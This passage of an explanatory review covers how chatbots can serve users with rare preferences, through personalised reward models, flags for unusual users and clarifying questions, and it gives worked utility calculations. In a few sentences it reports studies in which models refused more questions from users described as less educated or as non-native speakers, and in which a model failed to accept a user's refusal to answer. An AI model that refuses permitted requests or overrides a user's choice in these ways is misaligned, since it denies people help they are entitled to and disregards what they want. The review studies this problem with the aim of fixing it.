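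Real people are harder to predict than simulated ones. The P-GenRM model uses three of a person's past choices to write a description of what that person seems to value, then turns the description into weighted criteria for scoring answers. It predicted 65.32% of the PRISM comparisons correctly. To see whether it neglected small groups, the researchers grouped people by their inferred preferences, with between 18 and 930 comparisons in each group. When every group counted equally, average accuracy was almost the same, at 65.21%.

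An ordinary reward model based on the larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.44% over all comparisons but 60.64% when every group counted equally, so it did worse for small groups. This suggests P-GenRM removed a real disadvantage. But the groups came from P-GenRM's own method of describing people, which may have favoured it.

The two averages do not show that accuracy was the same for every group. It ranged from 58.06% to 75.08% across groups. Part of that range is surely chance, because half the groups had 105 comparisons or fewer. With 105 comparisons per group, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of nearly 5 percentage points, and the actual standard deviation across groups was 4. The results are therefore compatible with equal accuracy, but also with differences of several points.

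The groups also don't separate minority users from majority users. A person with rare preferences ends up in whichever group seems closest. If that group is large, errors about her will barely change its average.

If a repair did work well, clarifying questions would help much less. Suppose a repaired chatbot got 7.5 of the ten details right for minority users without asking, and still got 9 right for majority users. Average utility would be 8.85, higher than under any policy in the earlier table. A single question could then save a minority user at most 0.6 units, compared with an average of 6.38 before the repair. But PAFO's 75% accuracy on simulated comparisons doesn't show that a chatbot could get this many details right in real itineraries.

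### Repair also needs data from the same people

Both methods still need information from minority users. PAFO had 20 training comparisons from every simulated user, far more than one question. P-GenRM also needed the person's own choices. When it scored answers using only the preferences of eight similar people, its accuracy on PRISM fell from 65.32% to 57.65%.

A developer can at least pay for the data it uses in training. In the speech recognition survey, 75.5% of participants were willing to provide voice samples and another 17.9% said they might. Liang and Wassink argue that this would add to the work these speakers already do, and that companies should pay them and share decisions with them. One willing participant insisted on compensation.

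Paid annotation helps most when many people share a preference. A few hundred thrifty travellers could teach a chatbot what thrifty travellers want, and thousands of others would then have less to explain. If someone's combination of preferences is unique, nobody else can supply the data.

### Correcting, remembering and declining

Answering a question may take a user less effort than correcting a bad guess. Suppose the chatbot guesses at an itinerary, and a minority user corrects it with one remark as informative as an answer would have been. The remark takes her as much effort as an answer, and she has also had to read a bad itinerary. Majority users mostly have nothing to correct, so minority users do almost all the extra work.

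Guessing first can still be better for flagged users as a whole. In the worked example, asking first is better on average only if reading the bad itinerary is more than about 1.8 times as bad for a minority user as getting one wrong detail. The case for asking is stronger if she would have to make the same correction in every conversation, would not notice the mistake, or would give up on the chatbot, as many of the speakers gave up on voice technology. *Is That Clear?* (2026) raises a possible drawback of asking, which is that a question may make users feel that the chatbot understands them and so change how much they rely on its answer.

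If the chatbot remembers the replies, users don't have to give them again, and treating everyone alike lowers average utility much less. Suppose each user plans ten trips and belongs to the same group throughout. The chatbot asks everyone three questions before the first trip and follows the taste that most of the replies indicate, which identifies the right group 97% of the time. Average utility is then 8.51 per trip, compared with 8.20 if the chatbot asks nobody and 8.76 if it asks only flagged users. Asking everyone instead of only flagged users therefore lowers the average by 0.24, compared with 1.18 in the earlier table.

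The reward models provide some indirect evidence that remembering a few of a user's choices is enough to help. On conversations from the website Chatbot Arena, P-GenRM was right 59.78% of the time with one past choice, 64.62% with two and 72.68% with three. A fourth made no clear difference. With PAFO, the first past choice helped more than the second. In these tests the users had chosen between answers, and their replies to clarifying questions may be more or less informative.

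Memory can also mislead a chatbot, because someone may want short answers while driving and longer ones at home, or a cheap hotel on holiday and a comfortable one for work. Remembering a user's background could also make the answers worse. MIT News' *Study* describes an experiment in which researchers put short biographies before factual questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 answered less accurately when the biography described someone with less formal education or a non-native speaker of English. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11% of questions from users with both traits, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. These models are old, and the experiment did not test memory features or preferences. Still, it would be safer for a chatbot to remember that the traveller likes cheap hotels than to remember what she said about her education or income. She should also be able to see and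 delete what it has stored.

Users can also decline to answer, provided the chatbot accepts a refusal, which Gemini 2.5 Flash usually failed to do in tests by Luo and colleagues. Making a question optional greatly reduces the burden on people whom the system flags by mistake, because skipping it takes little more than the time to read it. It does less to make the situation fair. In the worked example, the chatbot still gets about nine details right for a majority user who declines, but only about one for a minority user who declines because she is short of time, unless it has another way to learn what she wants.

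## Whether a flag picks out the right users

The flag in the worked example marks 80% of minority users and 10% of majority users. Those rates were invented, and asking only flagged users is a good policy only if a real flag comes close to them. Researchers have proposed several signals that could serve as a flag, but they designed most of them for other purposes, and some reveal more about the request than about its sender.

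### Support rates and past choices

The most direct signal is a low support rate, which is what having rare preferences means. It is also relevant to the problem a flag is meant to detect, because Zhao and colleagues found that the accuracy of personalised reward models rose strongly with a user's support rate.

But the system needs some of the user's choices to calculate a support rate, and a chatbot has none for a traveller who is using it for the first time.

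A few choices would be enough to flag the right users if those choices were reliable. In the worked example, users make the choice typical of their group nine times in ten. A system that flagged everyone whose single recorded choice was unusual would flag 90% of minority users and 10% of majority users, which is slightly better than the assumed flag. After two unusual choices and no others, the system should follow the minority's taste without asking, so the choices that get a user flagged can also make the question unnecessary.

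Real choices are probably much less informative. If users made their group's typical choice only 60% of the time, the system would need about 30 choices per user to match the assumed flag. Flagging everyone with at least 16 unusual choices out of 30 would then select 82% of minority users and 10% of majority users.

### A wide estimate of what the user prefers

Another possible signal is how unsure the system is about the user. Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, places each user in a space of possible preferences. It represents her by a bell curve, whose centre is the best estimate of her taste and whose width shows how uncertain that estimate is. Each comparison i gives an estimate of its own, with centre μ_i and width σ_i, and VRF combines them as follows:

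$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2} \qquad \sigma_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

More precise estimates get more weight. If one comparison puts the user at 0 with a width of 1 and another puts her at 5 with a width of 2, the combined estimate is 1, with a width of about 0.9. More comparisons reduce the width further.

A system that flags users with wide estimates will not necessarily pick out those with rare preferences, because a wide estimate can come from a short history or from mixed tastes. One PRISM user in the paper had made only three comparisons, all consistent, and had a width of 0.75. Another had made ten, spread over five of the eight styles that the model had learned, and had a width of 0.56. The flag would mark most newcomers, including those with common preferences. It would tend to miss someone who had consistently chosen job-hunting advice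 in verse, because the system would be fairly sure of her taste. Missing her does no harm if the reward model has learned to predict her choices, but in PAFO's tests personalised models still predicted minority users' choices less accurately.

The formula for the combined width also leaves out the centres, so two comparisons that point in opposite directions give the same combined width as two that agree, if their individual widths are the same. VRF can reflect mixed tastes only by giving the individual comparisons larger widths.

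A user's distance from the nearest common style might be a better sign that her preferences are unusual. VRF calculates these distances but converts them into weights that always add up to one, so a user who is far from every style still looks like a mixture of them. Training also pulls each user's estimate towards the shared styles, which helps new users with ordinary tastes but could make an unusual user look more ordinary than she is.

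On PRISM, the typical gap between the predicted probability of a choice and how often people made it was 2.7 percentage points for VRF, compared with 8.4 for an ordinary reward model. But probabilities can be right on average and still be useless for finding minority users. In the first itinerary example, a system that gave every traveller a 74% chance of preferring the expensive plan would have no gap, although the true figure was 90% for one group and 10% for the other.

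### Uncertainty about the answer

Reward models can also estimate how unsure they are about an answer. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways of doing this. A common one is to train several small networks on top of the same language model, each of which predicts the reward. The average of their predictions is the reward r, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty u. The reward then has a plausible range:

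$$r(x, y) \pm \beta\, u(x, y)$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and β sets how wide the range is. The model counts as confident that one answer is better if the two answers' ranges do not overlap. For example, if the expensive itinerary has a reward of 1.05, the cheap one has 0, and both ranges extend 0.4 either way, the model counts as confident that the expensive one is better.

This formula does not include the user, so two travellers who send the same request get the same uncertainty. The signal also measures uncertainty due to limited data, which shrinks as developers collect more comparisons. With enough data, all the networks would assign the expensive itinerary the higher reward, even though a fifth of travellers would still want the cheap one. The signal may detect an unusual request, such as one for legal advice in verse, but the traveller's request was ordinary.

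This kind of uncertainty is hard to estimate even for its intended purpose. No method in *RewardUQ* did best across all model sizes, datasets and starting models. Increasing model size helped less and less, which the researchers attribute to larger models being more overconfident.

### Disagreement among several models

A system can also compare the answers of several models. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, give a request to five language models and group their answers by meaning. They then calculate the entropy of the groups:

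$$E = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here p_i is the share of answers in group i. Entropy is zero when all five models give the same answer, and it rises as their answers diverge. An entropy of 0.45 or more suggests that the request needs clarification. With natural logarithms, entropy is 0.50 when four answers match and one differs, so a single different answer is enough to pass this threshold.

Yang and colleagues use this entropy signal to label training data for a model that later decides by itself whether to ask. They combine it with another model's judgement of whether the request lacks important information, and a further model decides the label when the two disagree. A model trained on the combined labels correctly decided whether clarification was needed for 79.6% of requests in one test set and 62.0% in another, compared with 74.6% and 48.6% for a model trained on labels from entropy alone.

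Yang and colleagues combine the signals partly because models can give consistent answers to a request that lacks essential information. This is likely to be a particular problem for users with minority tastes, because models trained on similar preference data may all learn the majority's taste and give the same unsuitable answer. If five chatbots each choose the highest-reward answer, all five could give the traveller an expensive itinerary. The entropy of their answers would be zero, even though she is the kind of user who should be asked a question. If each chatbot instead chose the cheap itinerary 20% of the time, matching travellers' actual tastes, at least one of the five would choose it in 67% of cases.

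This is a conjecture, because the CLAIM tests label requests rather than users. But even when the models disagree, that shows only that people might want different things from the request, since the models would disagree just as much if a user with majority preferences had sent it.

### How late a flag may come

Of these signals, only support rates and VRF's estimates concern the individual user, and both need a record of her choices. When Dong and colleagues gave personalisation methods 30, 100 or 300 comparisons per new user, the best method was nearly as accurate as a separate reward model trained on all of a user's data. A simpler method, which applied the reward model of the existing user with the most similar choices, did only slightly better than a shared reward model. Matching would presumably work even less well for someone with rare preferences, since there may be no similar user.

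If each conversation yields three comparisons, a new user needs ten conversations to supply 30. A regular user might supply that many, but only after several unsuitable answers. Users who gave up before then because of those answers would never be flagged, so the flag would miss some of the people the reward model served worst.

VRF works with far fewer comparisons. With only one comparison per user, it beat the next-best method on new PRISM users by 1.9 percentage points, its largest lead. However, real people remained hard to predict. VRF correctly predicted 61.6% of new PRISM users' choices, compared with 60.2% for a shared reward model. A signal that improves predictions so little is unlikely to sort users as well as the assumed flag does.

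A flag can be too weak to justify a different guess but still good enough to justify a question. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (2025) shows that errors in measuring preferences can reduce the share of content that a recommender chooses for minority tastes. Suppose that 10% of users are in the minority and that a signal identifies each user's group correctly 85% of the time. A user flagged as being in the minority then has a 39% chance of belonging there. The majority's taste is still the better guess for that user, so a system that can only guess would never serve the minority's taste. But 39% is well above the level of about 20% at which a question became worthwhile in the worked example.

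### Rare preferences and careless answers

An unusual choice may also be a mistake rather than a matter of taste. *When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each from a dataset used to train image generators. For a prompt about the Titanic sinking into a glass of water, an annotator chose an image that the researchers considered obviously worse. For a prompt about a girl who used to be a cat, the annotator's choice seems to have been a matter of taste. When the researchers showed 25 people the same two images, 7 agreed with the annotator and 18 preferred the other image.

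Their training method, Adaptive-DPO, treats both kinds of label as something to suppress. It gives each label a score that combines two measurements, taken from several versions of the image generator during training:

1. The first is how strongly the generator's own predictions contradict the label.
2. The second is how much those predictions vary from one version to another.

The score u is the product of the two, and the label's weight in training is 1/(1 + ku). The researchers set k to 10 for one of their generators, so a score of 0.1 halves the weight and a score of 1 reduces it to an eleventh.

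To check the score, the researchers reversed 20% of the labels at random, and labels with higher scores were more likely to have been reversed. The score can therefore detect artificial errors, but this test does not show that it can distinguish errors from rare tastes. The researchers note that real minority labels differ from randomly reversed ones. On the original data, the method raised one automatic measure of image quality from 0.16 to 0.43. That measure, like the others in the paper, comes from a model that predicts what people generally like, so it would hardly register the loss of an unusual taste.

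Giving less weight to labels that record unusual choices may be reasonable for a generator that should please most people, but it would defeat the purpose of a flag, because those choices are the evidence that a user belongs to the minority.

A flag based on support rates has the opposite problem, since it may also mark careless users. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first answer in every pair. Someone who always agrees with the majority has a support rate of about 80%, someone who always prefers the second answer has one of about 20%, and someone who clicks at random has one of about 50%. The random clicker may be flagged because her rate is well below the typical figure, but a clarifying question would not help if she also answered it at random.

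Repeating a comparison can help separate users with unusual preferences from those who click at random. A user who follows her own taste nine times in ten will make the same choice twice in 82% of repeated comparisons, while a random clicker will do so in 50%. The system would need several repeated pairs to tell the difference, and each is extra work for the user. Dong and colleagues point out that choices are also less stable when people do not care much about the subject or when the answers are very similar. They think human consistency is unlikely to exceed 0.9, whereas most simulated users are perfectly consistent. Tests on simulated users therefore make rare preferences look easier to recognise than they are.

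### How accurate the flag has to be

In the worked example, asking a clarifying question leaves a flagged minority user 6.38 units better off on average and a flagged majority user 1.62 units worse off. Missing a minority user therefore does about four times as much harm as wrongly flagging a majority user. Asking flagged users has a net benefit as long as the flag marks fewer than about 3.9 majority users for every minority user.

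When 10% of users are in the minority, the assumed flag marks about 1.1 majority users for every minority user, which is well within this limit. If it still caught 80% of minority users but wrongly marked 20% of the majority, asking flagged users would lower the average cost from 1.80 to 1.58, instead of to 1.44. The benefit would disappear if it wrongly marked about 35% of the majority. If it wrongly marks 10% of the majority, asking is worthwhile as long as the flag catches more than about 23% of the minority, although the minority users it misses would still get the usual bad guess.

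Smaller groups are much harder to serve. The table shows how the same flag performs as the minority shrinks, and how few majority users it can wrongly mark before asking is no longer worthwhile.

| Minority's share of users | Chance that a flagged user is in the minority | Highest share of the majority the flag can wrongly mark |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 35% |
| 5% | 0.30 | 17% |
| 2% | 0.14 | 6% |
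| 1% | 0.07 | 3% |

With a 2% minority, the original flag marks 16 minority users and 98 majority users in every 1,000. A flagged user therefore has a 0.14 chance of belonging to the minority, which is below the threshold, so the system should guess. The flag is as accurate as before for each group, but there are now far more majority users for it to mark by mistake. Park and colleagues found that a system without a flag asks a small minority no questions, and an imperfect flag only lowers the minority size below which this happens, in this case from about 20% of users to about 3%.

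If questions were less burdensome, asking flagged users would be worthwhile with an even smaller minority. For example, if the burden were 0.3 units per question, asking them would be worthwhile even with a 2% minority.

The calculation also assumes that all minority users share one taste. If the 10% consisted of five groups of 2%, each with different preferences, a flagged user could still have a 0.47 chance of being unusual, but she would have only about a 0.09 chance of belonging to any particular group. One yes-or-no reply would not show which group she belonged to. The question would be worth less than 6.38 units to her, so the flag would have to be more accurate to justify asking it.

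### Testing a flag on real users

Published tests of these signals mostly measure something other than whether they flag the right users, such as how well a model predicts choices or whether a request needs clarification. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer, since it automatically sorts users of dialogue systems into majority and minority clusters. Its model predicted satisfaction better for some small subgroups than for the largest ones, but this does not show that the right users are in the minority cluster.

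Existing data from real people are also of limited use. Dong and colleagues examined only one dataset of human choices, in which people compared summaries of Reddit posts. They used data from the five most active annotators, each of whom agreed with the majority vote on 81% to 87% of comparisons. By the paper's definition, none of the five was a minority user, so the data can't show whether a flag would find such users.

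A proper test would need to establish who the minority users are independently of the flag, and then find out whether they benefit from being asked. It could work as follows:

1. The system records whether it would flag each participant, first when she arrives and again after 1, 5 and 30 choices. This shows how early the flag becomes useful.
2. All participants, flagged or not, compare the same set of answers, with some pairs repeated. Their choices give each person's support rate and consistency, and show how well the reward model predicts her preferences.
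3. The system then helps each participant with a real task. It asks a clarifying question of a random half of the flagged users and a random half of the others, and guesses for everyone else.
4. Participants rate the answers, and the researchers measure how long the questions took and how burdensome people found them.

The second step would measure the proportions of minority and majority users whom the flag marks. If the flag marks about 80% of minority users, about 250 of them would be enough to measure that proportion to within 5 percentage points. That means recruiting about 2,500 people if the minority makes up 10% of users, and about 12,500 if it makes up 2%.

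The random assignment in the third step matters most for the decision to ask. A flag that matches support rates well might mark people for whom a question does not improve the answers they get, perhaps because their preferences are too unusual for one reply to reveal, while people marked by a poorly matching flag might still benefit. The flag is a good reason to ask if the question helps flagged users enough to outweigh its burden and is not worth asking other users.

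## Which questions reveal unusual preferences, and how many are needed

Even a correct flag helps only if the system then asks a useful question and uses the reply well. Models often fail at this when they choose the questions themselves. In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) told 21 models to find out what a user wanted before answering. In 29.0% of comparisons, the resulting answers suited users worse than generic answers the models gave without asking anything.

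The researchers took ten existing sets of problems in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and social reasoning, and added simulated users who wanted different kinds of explanation. One patient might want a medical answer in plain, reassuring language, while another might want technical terms. Each user cared about only some of 20 to 25 possible features of an answer. The models could ask up to five questions, and the users replied briefly and volunteered nothing more.

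A language model scored how well each answer fitted the user:

$$\text{PrefAlign} = \sum_j w_j\, g_j$$

Here g_j is the answer's score on feature j, up to 5, and w_j is how much the user cares about that feature, with the weights adding up to 1. Each model answered in three conditions: without personalising (generic), after asking questions, and with the user's full list of preferences (fully informed). The score after questions is then rescaled so that the generic score is 0 and the fully informed score is 100. If generic answers averaged 3.0, fully informed answers 4.0, and answers after questions 2.9, the result would be −10.

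The 29.0% refers to 61 of the 210 combinations of model and problem set, not to the share of users who got a worse answer. Six of those 61 results were less than one point below zero. But the highest of the 210 results was 40.3, so no model achieved half of the improvement that full knowledge allowed. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Most models asked too few questions, with an average of about 1.5. Those that asked more tended to do better (a correlation of 0.445), but making models ask more did not reliably help. When models had to ask exactly two, four or eight questions, asking more improved the fit on social problems but worsened it on mathematics and science.

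Li, Bose and colleagues suggest that models also changed parts of their answers that had already suited the user. Personalising made the models less accurate too. They solved 65.2% of problems when they ignored preferences, 61.8% when they had the full list of preferences and 60.1% when they had to ask. Most of the drop therefore occurred even when the models didn't need to ask questions.

### Choosing a question by the information it should yield

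Instead of leaving the choice to a language model's judgement, a system can calculate how much each possible question should reduce its uncertainty about the user. This is the question's expected information gain:

$$I(q) = H(b) - \sum_y P(y)\,H(b_y)$$

H is the entropy from the previous section, applied here to the system's beliefs about the user and measured in bits, using base-2 logarithms. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. As before, b is the system's current beliefs and b_y is its beliefs after reply y.

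Suppose a chatbot thinks a flagged traveller is equally likely to be thrifty or to spend freely, so H is 1 bit. It could ask whether she would rather visit a free sight or a paid one. If 90% of thrifty travellers and 10% of the others choose the free sight, either reply would leave the chatbot 90% sure of her type, with 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the question yields 0.53 bits. It could also ask whether she would rather stay near the station or in the old town. If 60% of thrifty travellers and 40% of the others choose the station, this question yields only 0.03 bits, so the chatbot should ask about the sights.

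Information gain is easier to calculate than the value of a question because it ignores how much a wrong guess would matter. That omission is a serious drawback for users with rare preferences. If 2% of travellers need step-free routes, a question about this need can yield at most 0.14 bits on average. Asking whether a traveller prefers museums or parks can yield a full bit if travellers are evenly divided. A system that used only information gain would ask about museums first, even though a wrong guess about museums spoils an afternoon and a wrong guess about steps can make the whole plan unusable.

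A flag can correct this if it points to a particular preference. If it raised the probability that a user needs step-free routes from 2% to 30%, the possible information gain from asking about them would rise to 0.88 bits. A flag that marks her only as unusual may leave each rare preference too unlikely for the system to ask about.

### How CAPE learns which preferences go together

CAPE, the method in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, uses a few replies to predict preferences it has not asked about. It works as follows:

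1. The researchers collect complete profiles, which record what each user wants on every relevant feature of an answer. The tests used problems and simulated users from PrefDisco, with 50 users per problem.
2. For each feature, they fit a simple statistical model that predicts a user's preference from her preferences on the other features. It also estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
3. For a new user, CAPE starts from what the earlier profiles suggest about people in general.
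4. It scores each question it has not yet asked. One version estimates how much the reply would reduce its uncertainty about all the other features, and another picks the feature it is most unsure about.
5. The user replies with a level from 1 to 5 or says she has no strong preference, and CAPE updates its predictions.
6. After five questions, it predicts the full profile, including features it never asked about. GPT-4.1 then writes an answer to fit that profile.

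In one example, two users explained how they wanted a chatbot to answer a question about walking to work. CAPE first asked both whether they liked a conversational tone. When one strongly rejected it, CAPE next asked her about formal definitions, and asked the other about humour. CAPE found all three preferences for each user.

The researchers compared CAPE with a model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. During training, the model tried out questions and earned a reward if the final answer suited the user. The table shows what percentage of the gap between a generic answer and a fully informed one each method closed.

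| Method | Questions | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without special training | 5 | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| Average preferences of earlier users | 0 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 5 | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

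CAPE averaged 80.8%, compared with 68.5% for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needed 2.5 times as many questions as CAPE to do equally well in mathematics, and 7 times as many in medicine. On the other two sets, it did worse even with 15 questions than CAPE did with one.

But this comparison overstates how much the questions helped. Answers based on earlier users' average preferences reached 75.5% without any questions, so CAPE's five questions added only about 5 points. The model trained by reinforcement learning scored below 75.5% even after asking its questions. It had mostly learned a fixed routine, and in mathematics it asked every user the same questions.

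Which questions CAPE asked also mattered less than the calculation might suggest. When the system picked questions at random but still used the correlations to interpret the replies, its answers scored only 0.01 lower on a five-point scale than with the best selection rule. By another measure, careful selection saved about one question in six. Without the correlations, asking more questions improved only very slowly on answers based on the average profile. Even a mediocre question can therefore reveal a lot about ordinary users, though it may reveal less about users whose preferences do not go together in the usual way.

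### Users who break the usual pattern

Suppose half of all users want worked examples, but 80% of those who want detailed explanations do. At first, a system has only a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether a new user wants examples. If she says she wants detail, the system will guess that she wants examples too. This guess is right for 80% of the users who give that reply and wrong for the other 20%. Those 20% would have had a 50% chance of a correct guess if the system had ignored the correlation.

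The reply also lowers the system's uncertainty about worked examples from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, so a question about them looks less informative. If the user wants detail but not examples, the system is then more confident in its wrong guess and less likely to ask the question that would correct it.

The claim that CAPE serves such users badly is an inference from how it works. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* reports results averaged over all users, without separate figures for those with atypical profiles. Its test also excludes preferences that fewer than three users held. A 5-point average gain could come from a larger gain for typical users and a loss for atypical ones.

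*Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) states the condition on which such methods depend: data from earlier users are informative about a new user if their preferences come from the same population as hers and they faced a comparable task. A flagged user's preferences may not come from that population.

Their own method needs no data from earlier users. A language model reads a description of the task and the user, then estimates trade-offs such as how much the user would pay to save an hour of travel. The system starts from these estimates and updates them as the user makes choices. Across seven datasets of people's choices, in areas such as transport and car buying, the first predictions were 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than with no information. But on most of the datasets, describing only the task worked almost as well as describing the user too. The language model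 seems to have supplied mainly knowledge of what people in general want, and a flagged user may want something different.

The method's treatment of uncertainty is more relevant to her. Arcanjo and colleagues first asked the language model for a plausible range for each trade-off, but those ranges would have had to be about 16 times wider, so they used a fixed, broad range instead. Suppose a system starts with an estimate that a traveller would pay 30 francs to save an hour, while her own choices point to 10 francs, give or take 8. If the starting estimate has a width of 2, the weighting formula from the previous section gives a combined estimate of 28.8 francs, so her choices barely count. With a width of 32, it gives 11.2 francs.

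CAPE could also rely on its assumptions for too long. It calculates a prediction's uncertainty from which features the user has discussed and what she said about them, but not from whether her replies contradicted earlier predictions. Even if every earlier prediction about her was wrong, those errors don't increase its uncertainty about the next feature.

Since random questions did almost as well as carefully chosen ones, a system could use one question to check a confident prediction without losing much, preferably a prediction that would do harm if it were wrong. If the user's reply contradicted the prediction, the system could rely less on correlations and ask her directly about more of her preferences. The CAPE tests did not evaluate this suggestion.

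### Open questions, choices and examples

CAPE asks about features from a fixed list, so it cannot discover a preference that nobody put on the list. Other kinds of question leave the user more freedom. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 question people in three ways. It asked open questions, such as which hobbies they enjoyed and why. It asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether they liked articles about health. It also invented examples for them to judge, such as an article about fusion cuisine that they might want to read.

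The experiment had 388 participants, who spent five minutes explaining their preferences on one of three subjects: which articles they liked, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what counts as a valid email address. GPT-4 then predicted how they would judge new cases. Its predictions were often better when it had questioned people than when they had written a description of their preferences or labelled existing examples. Participants also found answering questions less work, and said the questions brought up considerations they had not thought of. Each combination of method and subject had only 20 to 30 participants, so the experiment is better evidence for asking in general than for any one kind of question.

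An open question helps a flagged user mainly by letting her mention something the system would never have asked about, such as needing step-free routes. But she has to know what matters, and in an unfamiliar city she may be able to name only the needs she deals with every day.

Yes-or-no questions are easier to answer, but the system must already suspect a preference to ask about it. Each answer also gives at most one bit of information, so the system may have to ask several questions before it asks about the preference that matters.

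Users can choose between options without knowing the city or describing their own taste. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) presents a method for generating these choices. A language model lists ten features that might matter, each option combines two of them, and the system shows the pair of options expected to reveal the most about the user's preferences. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) reports that this method learned people's tastes in news articles better than a language model alone, but that the fixed list of features greatly restricts what it can ask.

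A choice can also be hard to interpret. If the traveller picks a park over a palace, she may want to save money, enjoy being outdoors or be avoiding the palace stairs. A system that treats saving money as most people's reason for choosing parks will probably infer that reason here, so it may misread a user whose reason is rare. Asking her why she chose the park would help.

Examples work best for preferences that people recognise only when they see them. A traveller who reads a sample morning itinerary may realise she does not want to start at eight. However, an example takes longer to read than a short question, and a yes or no answer does not show which part she liked or disliked.

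The kinds of question also differ in how much they make a user disclose. Asking about her income, health or religion may require her to reveal something sensitive. Asking her to choose between two sights is less direct, although the system may still infer from her choice that she is short of money. An open question lets her decide what to mention.

The system can ask what the plan must provide without asking why. "Do you need step-free routes?" is enough to plan a trip, and someone with a pushchair or a heavy suitcase can answer yes as easily as someone with a disability. A user might want a vegetarian menu for religious, medical or ethical reasons, and the system does not need to know which. These recommendations are based on reasoning about what each question asks for, not on an experiment on sensitive traits.

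### How many questions, and when to stop

One question was enough in the earlier worked example because a flagged user could belong to only two groups. If the minority consists of five small groups, as in the variation in the previous section, there are 2.1 bits of uncertainty about her group, so identifying it would take more than two yes-or-no questions on average, even if her replies always matched her group's taste. If one reply in ten is atypical, each question yields at most 0.53 bits, and she would need to answer about four or more. A clear reply to an open question might identify her group at once.

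A system can often stop asking questions before it is certain what the user prefers. In PrefDisco, scores levelled off after three to five rounds of questions, and in Park and colleagues' sushi test, four questions gave the highest average utility. These numbers depend heavily on the task and on how much each question burdens the user, so they do not support a universal limit.

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models stop asking questions at the right time. Each simulated user made an ambiguous request with one of several meanings in mind. The model could ask up to five questions before answering. It earned 1 point for the right meaning and lost points in proportion to how much text it produced. It also lost points for unhelpful questions, including any asked when the meaning was already clear. The table shows results for four of the models on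 factual questions.

| Model | Average questions | Correct meaning | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.4 | 84% | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.2 | 79% | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.1 | 80% | 0.44 |
| K2Think V2 | 4.1 | 74% | −4.24 |

K2Think V2 asked the most questions and had by far the lowest score. Most of the points it lost were for the length of its text, which does not measure the user's time. But it also identified the right meaning less often than models that asked one or two questions, so the extra questions do not seem to have helped.

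Extra questions did not make up for poor replies. Qwen 3.5 Flash asked cooperative users 1.1 questions on average and was right 71% of the time. It asked users who contradicted themselves an average of 2.3 questions but was right 67% of the time. A system that keeps asking because the replies are unclear may do better to show the user a provisional answer.

Product search was the part of the benchmark closest to personal preferences, because users wanted one of several suitable products. Ta and colleagues measured each model's regret, which is how far its score fell below a reference planner's, scaled so that 1 is about as good as answering immediately. The three models asked between two and three questions on average. Llama 4 Maverick had a regret of 0.99, so asking barely improved its score. Qwen 3.5 Flash (1.07) and Grok 4.1 Fast (2.01) would have scored better by answering immediately.

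We can learn little about rare preferences from these results, because the benchmark treats every possible meaning as equally likely. It also excludes requests where one meaning was far more common than the others. A flagged user often makes this kind of request, where one guess is right for nearly everyone but wrong for her. A model could learn to stop asking questions at the right time on this benchmark and still stop too early with her, because the usual guess would already look safe.

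Asking every user the same number of questions is therefore a poor rule. In the worked example, the system has good reason to stop after a reply that fits the majority, but a second question can be worthwhile after an unusual reply. A fixed maximum still prevents a system that never becomes confident from asking users endless questions.

### Using the reply

A well-chosen question helps only if the model uses the reply properly. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on PACIFIC, a dataset of conversations about companies' finances. Before training, the models almost never asked about ambiguous requests. Afterwards, Llama asked a clarifying question for 68% of them and Qwen for 71%. But when they asked, Llama's final answer was right only 28% of the time and Qwen's only 18%. Across all ambiguous requests, Llama got 19% right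 and Qwen 13%.

Su and Healey conclude that the main difficulty for models is now answering after the user replies, rather than deciding whether to ask. Their figures do not fully separate this difficulty from asking the wrong question. GPT-4o simulated the user, and if a model's question missed the intended point, GPT-4o replied only that the question was irrelevant, which gave the model nothing useful to work with.

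An example in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), also from PACIFIC, shows how much the wording of a question can matter. The user asked for a figure from a company's accounts without naming the year. One model asked for "more context", the user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. Another asked which period the user meant, was told 2019, and gave the right figure. This is a single chosen example about an ambiguous request, but the same problem could easily arise with preferences. "Can you tell me more about what you want?" gives the traveller little idea of what to say, whereas asking whether she needs to avoid anything points her to the information the chatbot needs and still leaves the reply open.

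STaR-GATE, an early method for training models to ask questions, also shows that questions and answers need to improve together. GPT-4 read a description of each simulated user and wrote an ideal answer for that person. Mistral 7B, a smaller model, held ten practice conversations with the user without seeing the description. The researchers kept the conversation that made the ideal answer most probable, then trained Mistral on its questions from that conversation and its own final answer. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 72% of cases.

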